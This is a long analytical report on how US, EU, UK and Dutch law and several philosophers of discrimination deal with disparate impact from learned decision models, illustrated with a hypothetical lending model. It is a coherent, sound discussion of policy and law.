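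The FTC, like the Office of Legal Counsel, argues that disparate-impact liability pushes companies towards racial balancing. It adds that the business-necessity defence offers little protection in practice. This argument is too strong for a learned model, because a lender that can show what M0 is for, how well it predicts, and which alternatives it tried has a defence that does not require equal approval rates.

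The commission has a stronger case against estimating race from surnames and addresses. But if regulators reject those estimates, a lender outside the mortgage market has almost no accepted way to find out whether its lending outcomes differ by race.

### What statutes and private suits still cover

Private plaintiffs can still bring the claims that statutes and Supreme Court decisions allow. Workers can bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, whose text sets out the three steps, and under the age-discrimination act, although courts disagree about whether the latter lets job applicants bring them. Tenants and home buyers can bring them under the Fair Housing Act, relying on *Inclusive Communities*. The tenants who sued SafeRent used that act, and HUD's withdrawal would not have prevented their suit.

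The legal position of M0's lender depends on the kind of loans it makes. If they are mortgages, the Fair Housing Act applies as well as the credit statute, and an applicant from group B can bring a disparate-impact claim regardless of the CFPB's position. If they are personal loans, the federal claim rests on the credit statute alone. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a judge could reject the CFPB's interpretation. Even then, the lender might not be liable, because the credit statute protects a lender that acts in good faith on an official regulation, even if a court later strikes it down. It is an open question whether a lender that simply stops checking for disparities is acting "in conformity" with Regulation B, but its lawyers would certainly argue that it is.

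Two lawsuits challenge the regulation. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes their suit as the second.

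*NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in lending, housing, employment, education and health care. One example of such enforcement is the $2.5 million settlement that the Massachusetts attorney general reached in July 2025 with the student-loan company Earnest. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its underwriting model for disparate impact and had sent some refused applicants inaccurate reasons. It also said that one of the model's inputs, the average default rate at the applicant's college, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. The allegations covered measurement, justification and explanation, but the case settled, so no court ruled on them.

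### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known American law that requires companies to measure gaps in outcomes between groups. An employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

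The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares selection rates in the same way as the four-fifths guideline. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, so it would show a gap that affects only women from one racial group. It does not cover age or disability. Auditors may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The audit requirement sets no minimum ratio. An employer that used M0 to screen job applicants could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the model, without having to explain what it predicts or whether the employer had considered M1. The published ratio might help a rejected candidate begin a disparate-impact claim under another law, which is probably the audit's most useful effect.

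The ratio can also mislead when a tool produces scores, because the city's rules then compare the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B score above it, which gives a ratio of 0.67, but the employer interviews only the top 10%. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 14% of A and 6% of B would get an interview, a ratio of 0.40. The employer could still comply fully by publishing the 0.67 ratio.

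Evidence on compliance is weak. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough to be covered, and an employer with a bad ratio has a reason to decide that it does not.

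City enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years, which is unsurprising because candidates who never get a notice don't know there is anything to complain about.

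The published audits can't show how biased hiring tools in New York are, because they come from the small number of employers that chose to post them, and those employers probably have better impact ratios than the rest.

### States that require a justification

New Jersey has gone furthest in writing the full test into a regulation. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), in force since 15 December 2025, make a practice with a disparate impact unlawful unless it is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest and no less discriminatory alternative would achieve that interest. A "substantial" interest is a core interest directly related to what the organisation does. The practice must also actually achieve the interest, so an employer would need evidence that its model works.

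The burden of proving whether a less discriminatory alternative exists depends on the field. In employment, a worker can still win after the employer proves necessity by showing that such an alternative exists, much as under Title VII. Landlords and home lenders have to prove that none exists. A home lender can do this by identifying the options it considered and explaining how and why it chose among them. This is close to the duty to search for alternatives that Black, Koepke and colleagues proposed.

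Several details matter for learned models:

- Both sides need empirical evidence, such as selection rates by group. Speculation and anecdotes are not enough.
- A challenger may attack a policy that will predictably cause a disparity once the organisation has approved or announced it, but not while staff are still debating it. A lender can therefore compare M0 with M1 internally without exposing each candidate model to a claim.
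- An organisation that relies on a vendor's system must take reasonable steps to ensure that the system complies, so an employer could not simply point to Workday.
- An employer that uses a hiring tool without adequate testing runs a risk that the tool has a disparate impact. The division's example is software that reads personality from faces after testing mainly on white people without disabilities.

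New Jersey adopted the 1978 federal guidelines on employment tests as state law and applied them to every characteristic it protects. If the federal government withdraws the guidelines, employers in New Jersey will still have to follow them.

The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on 3 September 2026 to block New Jersey's disparate-impact rules (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). It argues that federal law overrides the rules and that they violate equal protection because lenders would make race-conscious choices to avoid liability. It also objects that a challenger can use national or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and need not show that a disparity is large.

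The text partly supports this complaint. The rules list national statistics as evidence that may be relevant, depending on the facts, and set no minimum gap, so a lender with approval rates of 60% and 58% for two groups could in principle have to justify the difference. The association is less persuasive when it argues that a clause on diversity lets that interest justify a practice on its own. The clause provides only that such an interest "may" qualify after an inquiry into the facts.

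California's employment rules on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, give employers an incentive to test for bias. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested, how recent and thorough the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded. An employer that found a gap and did nothing may be worse off than one that fixed it, but not testing can also count against an employer. Employers must keep the system's data for four years, so a worker's expert should be able to rerun much of the analysis. The rules define a proxy as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one but, like the academic definitions, do not specify how close the correlation must be.

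Two other states made narrower changes. New York State amended its Human Rights Law in December 2025 so that workers can challenge a practice for its discriminatory effect without proving intent. This keeps such claims available in state courts if the federal doctrine ends. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and specifically from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. The ban would remove postcodes, M0's most obvious problem input, from a hiring model, but the model could rebuild the same information from other inputs.

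### Intent in Texas and disclosure in Colorado

By contrast, Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

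As a result, most of what an auditor can measure has no legal effect under the act. M0's gap, its over-inclusion and the existence of M1 would be circumstantial evidence at best. The best evidence would be internal messages showing that staff chose the postcode because of whom it excluded. A model that learned the same pattern without anyone noticing would not violate the act. Texas employers still have to comply with Title VII.

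Colorado replaced the most demanding American law on AI discrimination with a disclosure law. Besides the duty of reasonable care that xAI challenged, the 2024 act would have required deployers of "high-risk" systems to run a risk-management programme and write an annual impact assessment. Each assessment would have described the system's purpose, its data, the measures used to judge its performance, any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce them. A lender's assessment would therefore have recorded much of what the lender would have to prove in court.

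Companies called Colorado's AI Act unworkable and especially hard on small firms, and the legislature delayed it. After xAI sued and the Justice Department joined the case, Colorado repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with SB 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) reports that the new act drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the impact assessments, and doesn't mention discrimination. The new act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, provided the attorney general has finished the necessary rules.

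The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or government services. It would treat the applicant M0 refused as follows:

1. Before using M0, the lender must give notice that it uses such technology. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. Within 30 days of a refusal, the lender must describe the decision and M0's role in it in plain language.
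3. The applicant may ask for the personal data the lender used and correct anything inaccurate.
4. The applicant may ask a trained person with authority to override M0 to reconsider the decision, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable.

The same rights apply to someone who gets a loan on materially worse terms. Developers must give deployers documents on the system's intended uses, known risks and training data categories. Both must keep records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins.

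These rights help an applicant whose file contains a mistake, such as a missed payment that never happened, to find the error and get a new decision. They do little for a creditworthy applicant from B whose data are all correct. That applicant will not learn the approval rates for A and B, and the reviewer has no duty to consider them. The three years of records could be useful to someone who sues under another law, since they must identify which version of the model made the decision.

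California's privacy rules will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Businesses that wholly or substantially replace human judgement with automated technology in significant decisions will have to give notice, explain the logic and outcome on request, and offer a way to opt out or appeal to a person. Much of the data banks hold is exempt because a federal financial-privacy law already covers it. Connecticut's 2025 amendments to its privacy law, in effect since July 2026, let people question the result of significant automated decisions and ask for the reason.

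### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves as well as the decisions made with them. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job candidates as "high-risk" and places most duties on the provider, the company that develops the system. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main requirements for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

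Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Providers must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. M0 is an example, because its refusals limit the repayment records that the next model learns from.

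Article 10 also addresses the shortage of data on group membership. EU data-protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion and health, though not sex or age. Article 10 lets a provider use sensitive data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The provider must limit access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. American lenders have no comparable permission except in mortgage lending.

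The act does not set a maximum gap or require a provider to compare M0 with M1. A provider that examined its data carefully and found a gap would have to decide what measures were "appropriate". Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail, but whether a gap is lawful still depends on the equality directives.

Deployers have separate duties. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, and what they will do if that harm occurs. Under Article 86, a person who is significantly and adversely affected by a high-risk system's output can obtain from the deployer a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right overlaps with the one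 the European Court of Justice recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but it also covers decisions in which a human took part.

### Justifying a profile in Britain and the Netherlands

British law has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the duty to justify the distinctions an AI system draws between people comes mainly from the proportionality test in the Equality Act 2010. Courts usually ask whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting equal treatment, whether the rule is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less harmful measure would achieve it, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

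*Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012) shows how specific a justification has to be. A police legal adviser in his sixties could not reach the top pay grade without a law degree, and he would have had to retire before finishing one. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the tribunal had not properly examined whether requiring the degree was appropriate and reasonably necessary. A requirement that helps to recruit new staff is not automatically justified for people already doing the job. By the same reasoning, a lender that justifies M0 for new applicants might have to justify it again before using it to cut existing customers' credit limits.

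Public bodies must also consider equality before they act. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against a police force that had used live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret, but the court held that this did not relieve the force of its duty. A public body can therefore break the law by failing to check for bias, whereas a private lender in Britain can wait until someone challenges it.

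The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, has turned the same kind of test into a working tool. Its framework for risk profiling, first published in 2021 and later revised, is for public bodies that use profiles to choose whom to check for fraud or other violations. It deals with discrimination by race and nationality. In substance, a public body has to answer these questions:

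- Does the profile use race or nationality, or criteria that select people of some origins more often?
- What precise aim does the profile serve?
- What evidence shows that the criteria identify people who break the rules?
- Could the body achieve the aim with other criteria or another method, such as random checks?
- Is the benefit large enough to justify the harm to the people it selects?

A body that cannot answer all of these questions should not use the profile. The last three questions each have a measurable part. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 home visits based on a profile and finds 200 violations, while 1,000 random visits would find 150. A minority group makes up 30% of the population but 60% of the people the profile wrongly selects. The profile then sends inspectors to 480 innocent people from the minority, while random selection would send them to about 255. The agency would have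 to argue that finding 50 more violations justifies visiting 225 more innocent people from one group. The framework requires the agency to give these numbers and defend them, but it cannot settle whether the argument succeeds.

The Dutch government had good reasons to want such a tool. Its tax authority had used a risk model for childcare benefits in which non-Dutch nationality raised a parent's score. From 2012 to 2023, the agency that pays student grants used a profile to decide whose homes to visit when checking for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The criteria were type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, not origin, but students with a migration background received visits far more often. The agency had never properly established that the criteria worked. The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million to compensate more than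 10,000 students.

Other Dutch audits found ordinary failures of documentation and control. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the government, and only three met its basic requirements. Some agencies had not checked for bias, and some did not adequately supervise the suppliers they depended on.

Amsterdam's experience suggests that careful preparation may not be enough to prevent bias. MIT Technology Review and its reporting partners described in 2025 how the city built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, left out sensitive inputs, consulted outside experts and tested it for bias. The first version wrongly flagged people with non-Western backgrounds more often, so the developers reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank. In a live pilot, the model was biased in a different direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women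 more often. It also found no more problem applications than caseworkers did, and the city abandoned it.

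## What tests written for human lawmakers miss in learned models

In most of their tests for unequal treatment, courts assume a written rule. Lawmakers wrote it for a purpose, it names the people it covers, it stays the same until someone amends it, and voters can remove the people responsible. None of this is true of the pattern a model learns from data. Amsterdam, for example, found out whom its reweighted welfare model burdened only when it ran the live pilot, while a council that amended a written rule could have found out by reading the new text.

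### Where a model differs from a statute

Judges compare a law with its purpose partly to learn about the people who passed it. In *Cleburne*, the city's reasons fitted its permit rule so badly that the Supreme Court attributed the rule to prejudice. Creel and Hellman (2022) note in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that American lawyers often describe this kind of review as a way to "smoke out" illegitimate purposes.

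A poor fit is weaker evidence of prejudice in a model than in a law, because it often comes from overfitting, or learning accidental patterns in the training data. Creel and Hellman describe a system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans. Because people with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance, it had learned to spot the word PORTABLE, which the ambulance's scanner stamped on its images. A good fit doesn't rule out discrimination either. Race and sex can predict loan default or job performance, so a firm could gain efficiency by discriminating.

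Under ordinary rational-basis review, courts accept purposes that lawmakers never had. They would excuse almost anything in M0, because avoiding defaults would justify every input that predicts default. A court can ask the lender why it chose the target and the threshold, since people made those choices. But nobody decided to penalise people in South, so the only reason the lender can give for that penalty is that living there predicted default.

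Courts also decide how strictly to examine a law based on the trait it names, but M0 has no named trait. It refuses 1,000 people whose records produced scores above 10%, and a judge has no obvious group to compare them with.

Retraining causes a different problem. A court that upholds a statute approves a text that will still apply next year. But if the lender retrains M0 and gets M1, 100 of the 2,000 applicants receive a different decision even though M1 is exactly as accurate, and the court's approval of M0 doesn't cover those decisions.

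Judges defer to legislatures on ordinary laws partly because they expect voters to correct bad ones, as the Supreme Court explained in *Cleburne*. Applicants can't vote out a software vendor, and even when a public agency buys the model, the legislature has usually approved at most the purchase, not the distinctions the model draws. For loan applicants, the nearest substitute for a vote is applying to another lender, which helps only if other lenders decide differently.

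### Groups that no law protects

*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) examines people whom a model disadvantages for reasons unrelated to race, sex or any other protected characteristic. Some belong to familiar groups, such as dog owners or video gamers, while others share a pattern of mouse movements or web traffic that has no name. Wachter reports that some Dutch insurers charged more if a customer's flat number included a letter, as in 4A, and that some lenders have considered how fast an applicant scrolls through a website.

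Wachter concludes that existing discrimination law rarely covers these groups. The European Court of Justice has long resisted adding new protected characteristics. The groups usually have no history of oppression, and it is often unclear who receives the better treatment. But she argues that the harm is the same, because people lose control over their access to loans, jobs and housing. A model creates characteristics that people cannot change in practice, which she calls artificial immutability. It has five sources:

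- **Opacity.** Applicants don't know which data or cutoffs the lender uses.
- **Vagueness.** The lender discloses that online behaviour counts, but not which behaviour helps.
- **Instability.** The criteria change as the model learns, so an applicant can't plan around them.
- **Involuntariness and invisibility.** Software records things like eye movements, which people can't control and may not notice.
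- **Lack of a social concept.** The group makes sense only to the model.

Wachter wants criteria to be stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and linked to the decision by evidence or at least intuition. She would require firms to justify their data and inferences before using them, and would let people challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards. The lender behind M0 could meet part of this standard by publishing how many decisions each retraining changes and which inputs an applicant could realistically change within a year.

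Immutability has worked poorly as a test for which traits deserve protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* notes that people can choose their religion or marital status, and treating someone worse for either can still be discrimination. Wachter accepts that some fixed traits are fair criteria, such as intelligence for university admission, but replies that her theory only identifies a lack of control and leaves open whether a lender can justify that lack of control. This makes the theory more defensible but less useful, because a court would still need a separate test for what counts as a justification.

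An input can also become less predictive when applicants are able to change it. If applicants knew that lenders penalised their browser, they could install another in a few minutes, and once enough of them did so, the browser would stop predicting default. Paying off debts, by contrast, lowers the risk of default itself. A better rule might require that applicants can improve their scores by becoming safer borrowers, not merely that they can change an input.

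The theory may also cover too much. A loan officer's hunch is as opaque as M0, and an applicant who lost a job in a factory closure had no control over that either. Being in one of these groups might lead to a single loan denial and never matter again, but it becomes much more serious if the same people lose out everywhere.

### One mistake repeated across a market

Creel and Hellman think that an arbitrary refusal by one lender usually wrongs nobody. They interpret "arbitrary" to mean poorly suited to the lender's own aims. An applicant who complains about this is in effect asking the lender to pursue its profits more efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason why the lender would owe the applicant that. They make exceptions for broken promises, people who relied on published criteria, and settings such as criminal justice.

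The conclusion is different when many firms make the same mistake. If one lender refuses an applicant for a bad reason, the applicant can go to another, but if every lender refuses, the applicant loses access to credit. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and that an arbitrary method has none. Even an accurate method may lack a sufficient justification, because its accuracy shows only that refusing people is good for the lenders.

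In the lender's example, M0 refuses 450 of the 1,400 applicants who would repay, or 32%. Suppose five lenders are equally accurate and everyone applies to all of them. If all five use M0, the same 450 creditworthy people get no loan anywhere. If the lenders' mistakes were independent, only about five people would be refused by all of them. Real lenders would fall between these cases because they see similar records. Whether the mistakes were shared or independent, each lender's audit would show a 32% error rate and the same gap between groups. Finding the people refused everywhere would require comparing decisions across lenders.

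Breaking up a dominant vendor may not prevent this, because rival firms often train on the same data. Creel and Hellman cite research finding that medical deep-learning systems relied disproportionately on patients from California, Massachusetts and New York. Models trained on one popular image collection also made similar mistakes to one another.

Their remedy uses model multiplicity. If 1,000 people apply for a job and ten are qualified, one model might pick nine of the ten and miss Juan, while an equally accurate model misses Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each of five employers chooses between the two at random, the chance that all five reject him is about 3%.

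One objection is that anyone can define a "group" after the fact as the people a model got wrong, and every imperfect model would then be unfair to that group. Creel and Hellman agree that a single misclassification is not unfair. They object to the same person being misclassified repeatedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative from non-comparative complaints. Juan's complaint seems non-comparative, because he would still have it if the errors fell equally on men and women of every race.

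The cost of randomising is a more serious difficulty. Creel and Hellman expect firms to lose little or nothing, which is plausible if everyone applies to every firm, but borrowers usually stop once they get a loan. If a second lender sees only the 1,000 people M0 refused, and makes independent mistakes at M0's rates, it will approve about 305 people who repay and 46 who default. At $1 gained per repaid loan and $9 lost per default, it loses about $107. Lenders would therefore have good reason to be stricter with people others had refused, which would restore the exclusion. The remedy suits hiring better, because an employer that interviews Juan instead of Alice loses nothing.

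Creel and Hellman accept that both the degree of exclusion and the importance of what people are excluded from matter, but they do not say how many refusals are too many. Answering that would require records from the whole market, which few regulators have.

### The argument that existing law suits algorithms

Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler, in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026), reject the view that algorithms have outgrown civil-rights law. They argue that disparate-impact law works better against algorithms than against people, for three reasons:

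- **Consistency.** An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, while a manager's judgement may vary with mood or the time of day. This makes a gap easier to attribute to one practice.
- **Replicability.** A challenger can run the algorithm again with different inputs and test alternatives, which nobody can do with a manager's mind.
- **Flatness.** A model is one process with fixed weights. A manager's decision may mix stated criteria, workplace culture and unconscious bias, each of which could produce a gap independently.

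On this view, human thought is at least as hard to inspect as a model, and *Griggs* let workers prove their case from results alone, so the common complaint that models are black boxes is misplaced. Opacity can even hurt the defendant, because a company that can't explain its model will struggle to show that the model is job related.

Few such lawsuits have succeeded, which Kim and Eisler attribute to a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler propose three reforms:

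1. Courts would let testers sue over algorithms. Since *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), people who pose as home seekers to detect discrimination have been able to sue under the Fair Housing Act. Testers would now submit invented profiles to screening software.
2. Employers, lenders and landlords would report algorithmic outcomes by protected group, much as large employers already report the make-up of their workforce.
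3. Regulators could demand total results for each group, without seeing source code or trade secrets.

Reporting would help most with M0. Because M0 has no field for group, testers who submitted identical records for groups A and B would find no difference. They would need profiles that reproduced the differences between the groups' real records. Testing is much better at catching a language model that reacts to names. The reports would have to cover applicants, because workforce figures don't show who was refused. To file these reports, many lenders would need to estimate their applicants' race.

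Language models are less consistent than Kim and Eisler suggest. They acknowledge that the models include randomness but argue that the overall pattern across many people remains stable, citing an audit in which An and colleagues had language models score generated CVs. That is a fair point about one model with one prompt, but Karvonen and Marks found that adding details about the employer to the prompt could open a large gap in interview rates. The practice to challenge is therefore the model together with the prompt and answer format, which each employer may set differently. Workday makes a version of this argument when it says that customers configure its features.

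Retraining makes it harder to decide what counts as one practice. Suppose a lender replaces its model every quarter, and each version approves 55 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B. The gap is about 1.4 standard deviations for each version, which chance could easily explain. Over the whole year it is about 2.8, which makes chance a doubtful explanation. A court would therefore find a statistically significant gap only if it treated the lender's training procedure, rather than each version, as the practice. That approach is more sensible, because otherwise a lender could avoid liability by retraining often. Challengers can rerun an old version only if the lender has kept it.

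Flatness is a problem for the essay's account of what the law is for. Kim and Eisler say the least controversial purpose of disparate-impact law is to expose hidden discriminatory intent, and that algorithms are ideal for this because their disparities are easy to measure. But if a model has no motives, we learn little about intent from a precisely measured gap. M0 could penalise South without anyone at the lender having noticed. The gap becomes evidence of intent only alongside other evidence, such as a record that the lender saw M1 and refused it.

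They also argue that courts need not worry about discouraging legitimate business judgement, because there is "no human discretion to chill". This is true of the patterns a model learns, but people at the lender chose the target, the threshold and how much profit to give up for a smaller gap. Deciding whether to accept the 8% loss from M2 is the kind of judgement that defendants ask courts to respect.

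Kim and Eisler's diagnosis fits hiring and housing fairly well, since the statutes there still cover disparate impact and applicants rarely learn what happened to others. It fits consumer credit less well, because under the CFPB's 2026 rule a borrower with perfect data on M0's approval rates might have no federal claim. Better information wouldn't settle how much accuracy a lender must give up, either. Kim and Eisler also recognise that fixing a gap may require a developer to take race into account in ways the Supreme Court increasingly restricts. Their essay covers only gaps between protected groups, so it doesn't help Juan.

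### What the tests are for

One possible purpose of these tests is to expose intent. Philosophers have proposed several others by asking what makes discrimination wrong, and the answer to that question determines what an auditor should look for.

| What makes discrimination wrong | What an auditor would check | What statistics can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| It demeans people | What refusing people on this ground has meant in that society | The meaning |
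| It disrespects people as individuals | Whether the lender considered evidence of the applicant's own choices | How much attention is reasonable |
| It harms people, especially those who are already badly off | What happens to people after a refusal | How much extra weight the worst off should get |
| It fails to treat people as equals, in one of several ways | Group standing, freedom to plan one's life, and access to basic goods | Whether people must live with their group always in mind |
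| It relies on a false generalisation | Whether the pattern holds for new applicants | Whether a true generalisation is acceptable |

Deborah Hellman, who co-wrote *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, defends the first account. She argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which depends on the act's social meaning and the power of the person doing it. Suppose everyone in South kept their original browser and everyone in North installed a new one. A lender that penalised people for living in South and a lender that penalised them for their browser could make the same decision about every applicant, so their accuracy, selection rates and error rates would be identical. But if banks had once redlined South, refusing people because they live there would repeat an old insult in a way that refusing them over a browser would not. An auditor would have to learn the city's history to tell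 the two lenders apart.

Hellman adds that a decision made under a neutral rule can be wrong because it compounds an earlier injustice. An auditor could trace where an input came from, for instance by checking whether short credit histories in B resulted from past refusals. Critics of her main account respond that social meaning has no moral weight of its own. If a tourist uses a slur without knowing what it means and hurts nobody, it is hard to say why that is wrong.

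Eidelson (2015) argues that the wrong of discrimination is disrespect, which includes failing to give someone's interests the weight they deserve. Treating people as individuals requires paying reasonable attention to how they have run their own lives, and recognising that they can choose not to do what the statistics predict. Suppose an applicant from South sends the lender five years of receipts for rent paid on time, and M0 has no field for them. A lender that has someone read the receipts shows more respect than one that discards them, even if both refuse the same people.

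Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, another philosopher of discrimination, disagrees, arguing that statistical judgements don't violate a right to be treated as an individual, that they may be more accurate, and that better information takes time and money. Eidelson leaves open how much information a decision-maker must seek, and he doesn't regard indirect discrimination as the same kind of wrong as direct discrimination. On his view, the law may still ban unjustified gaps like M0's to open opportunities to disadvantaged groups, but the gap alone would not show that anyone had disrespected them.

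Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and gives more weight to harm to people who are already badly off. This account gives an auditor the most to measure. The lender could follow refused applicants to see whether they borrowed elsewhere at higher rates, lost a home or gave up a course. But the harms he has in mind build up over many decisions, and one lender's share may be tiny. The account also has trouble explaining why discrimination is wrong when it does no harm. In an example from the encyclopedia entry on discrimination, an employer fires a woman because he dislikes women, but she then finds a better-paid job and nobody ever learns his motive. Most people think he wronged her, but a study of outcomes would show that she was better off.

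Moreau, in *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality*, argues that discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in three ways, any one of which is enough to make it wrong. It can unfairly subordinate a group, deny people basic goods, or infringe their deliberative freedom, meaning their freedom to make choices without constantly treating a trait as a disadvantage. A refused mortgage is more likely than a refused store card to deny someone a basic good, even if M0 produces the same gap for both. Lost freedom is harder to detect. If people from B avoid renting in South because they expect lenders to hold it against them, or leave an alumni group off their CVs, the lender's data will record only an address and a shorter CV, so an auditor would have to ask the people themselves.

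Critics doubt that Moreau's three wrongs are separate. Hellman (2021), in *Three ways of failing to treat others as equals*, argues that denying people basic goods or freedom matters because it subordinates them. Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, also denies that deliberative freedom provides a distinct objection to discrimination. Even if the critics are right, interviews about how people plan their lives would still give an auditor evidence of subordination.

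Frederick Schauer's 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* argues that a generalisation about a class can be sound even if most members don't fit it, as long as they fit it more often than others do. Judgements that seem individual also rely on generalisations, such as a loan officer's belief that nervous applicants are hiding something. On this account, M0's refusals look reasonable, because 55% of the people it refuses would default, compared with 30% of all applicants. An auditor can check nearly everything the account requires by testing the model on new applicants.

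But the law must require more than soundness, since the Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's beer law even though the generalisation behind it was sound. The reasons for forbidding a sound generalisation have to come from outside the statistics. Schauer accepted that there can be good ones, for example that people tend to give traits like race more weight than the evidence supports.
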